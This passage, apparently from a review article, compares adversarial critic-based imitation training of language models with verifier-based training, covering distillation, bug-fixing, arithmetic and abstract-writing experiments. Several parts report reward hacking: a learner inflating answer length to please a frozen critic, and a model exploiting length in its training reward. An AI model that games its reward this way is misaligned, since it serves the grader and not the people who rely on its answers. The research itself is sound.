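Open conversation often has no single right answer, so style makes up more of the difference between expert and learner. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to score GPT-5-Chat's answer above a smaller model's answer to the same prompt. They then used GPT-4o to grade the smaller model.

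| Model | GPT-4o score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 51.7 | 329 |
| 14-billion-parameter model, before training | 50.0 | 322 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on GPT-5-Chat's answers | 50.6 | 319 |
| The same model, adversarial training | 52.1 | 439 |

Adversarial training produced the best score but the worst match in length. The resulting model's answers also shared fewer word sequences with GPT-5-Chat's than the fine-tuned model's did, which Ye and colleagues interpret as learning the teacher's overall style instead of its exact wording. Part of the higher score may reflect grader bias toward long answers, a risk that Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge in their own evaluation. Ye and colleagues chose the best-scoring saved version from those whose answers were of acceptable length, so the adversarial loop alone did not determine the final length.

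Wiliński and colleagues made this kind of shortcut visible by restricting the critic to eight named features, including length and another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Their first critic gave length a positive weight. When they froze it, the learner's answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the expert's averaged 532. By then, the critic ranked a learner's answer above an expert's about 92% of the time. When they kept updating the critic, the learner's answers stayed near 648 tokens, and the critic could barely distinguish them from the expert's. A grader preferred the learner trained with the updated critic to the original model in 85.8% of decided comparisons, compared with 58.1% for the learner trained with the frozen critic.

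Removing length from the features nearly eliminated the difference, with win rates of 84.6% and 83.7%. So in this experiment, fresh negatives mainly corrected one bad feature, which a person who could read the critic might have deleted instead. The ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness also supplied a measure of quality that the critic did not have to learn.

Imitating a model can reproduce its faults. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the reward a model was trained on by comparing its answers with those of a baseline model, without an adversarial loop. The reconstructed reward correlated at 0.89 or above with the true training reward, and it included features the model had exploited, such as length. Even an accurate reconstruction of an expert model's training reward can therefore differ from what its designers intended.

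### Where style is easier to detect

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix bugs in short Python programs, using 22,000 human fixes. When the only reward came from the discriminator, the model copied the small edits that people make, but its accuracy did not improve. Damani and colleagues conclude that edit style is easier to imitate because it is visible in every demonstration, while correctness is only implicit.

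They then multiplied the discriminator's score by a verifier's result. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed small. Training on the verifier alone gave similar accuracy, but the learner rewrote whole programs. The discriminator therefore helped with the part of the goal it could detect, which was keeping the edits small.

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, are more optimistic about the loop by itself. They argue that once the learner has copied the expert's length and wording, the judge can no longer use these to tell their answers apart and has to find deeper differences. Their method, RAL, uses a separate judge that reads one answer at a time. The reward is the judge's probability that the answer is the expert's, which avoids the randomness of a sampled label. The program also pauses the judge's updates when the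 judge becomes too accurate.

On four-digit multiplication, judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained the learner about as well as a verifier. RAL also matched the verifier at converting a molecule's structure into its chemical formula. On Countdown-Code, where the learner writes an arithmetic expression into a Python file, larger judges did better. Training with a 32-billion-parameter judge overtook training with the verifier after 4,000 steps.

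These comparisons favour RAL somewhat, because Bou and colleagues trained it for longer than the verifier baselines. They also report each method's best accuracy at any point in training, and finding that point requires a verifier. But the learner's improvement came entirely from the judge's reward. Numbers and formulas leave little room for style, so the improvement is stronger evidence than RARO's poetry results that a critic can lead a learner towards correct answers.

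A small calculation shows how these results can be consistent. Suppose the expert always makes small edits and the learner makes them 10% of the time. A judge that uses only edit size assigns a $D$ of 0.91 to small edits and 0 to large ones, so the learner switches to small edits whether or not they fix the bug. After that, edit size no longer affects the score.

The rest depends on how well the judge can detect correctness. Suppose the expert is always right and the learner is right half the time.

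| Judge | Average $D$ for a right answer | Average $D$ for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises every right answer | 0.67 | 0 |
| Accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 0.505 | 0.485 |
| Cannot tell | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second judge still favours correctness, but very weakly. If the learner produces one right answer and one wrong one, the right one gets the higher score only 36% of the time and the wrong one 16%. Correctness can therefore be harder to detect than other differences, as long as the judge can still detect it after the learner has removed the easier differences. This could explain why larger judges helped on Countdown-Code. The discriminator in the bug-fixing experiment was only as large as the learner, so a stronger one might have done better.

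However, a larger critic does not always help. When Ye and colleagues doubled the size of the critic for their 7-billion-parameter model, the model's score fell from 50.8 to 50.5. They recommend keeping the two models balanced, since a critic that tells the answers apart too easily gives little guidance. RAL's pauses may prevent this problem, but the tasks also differ, and no experiment isolates the cause.

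Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only a title. Human scientists and other language models found its abstracts harder to tell from real ones than abstracts written by leading commercial models. The result shows that the model imitates well. No verifier exists for this task, and testing whether an abstract looks real does not measure whether the experiment it describes would work.
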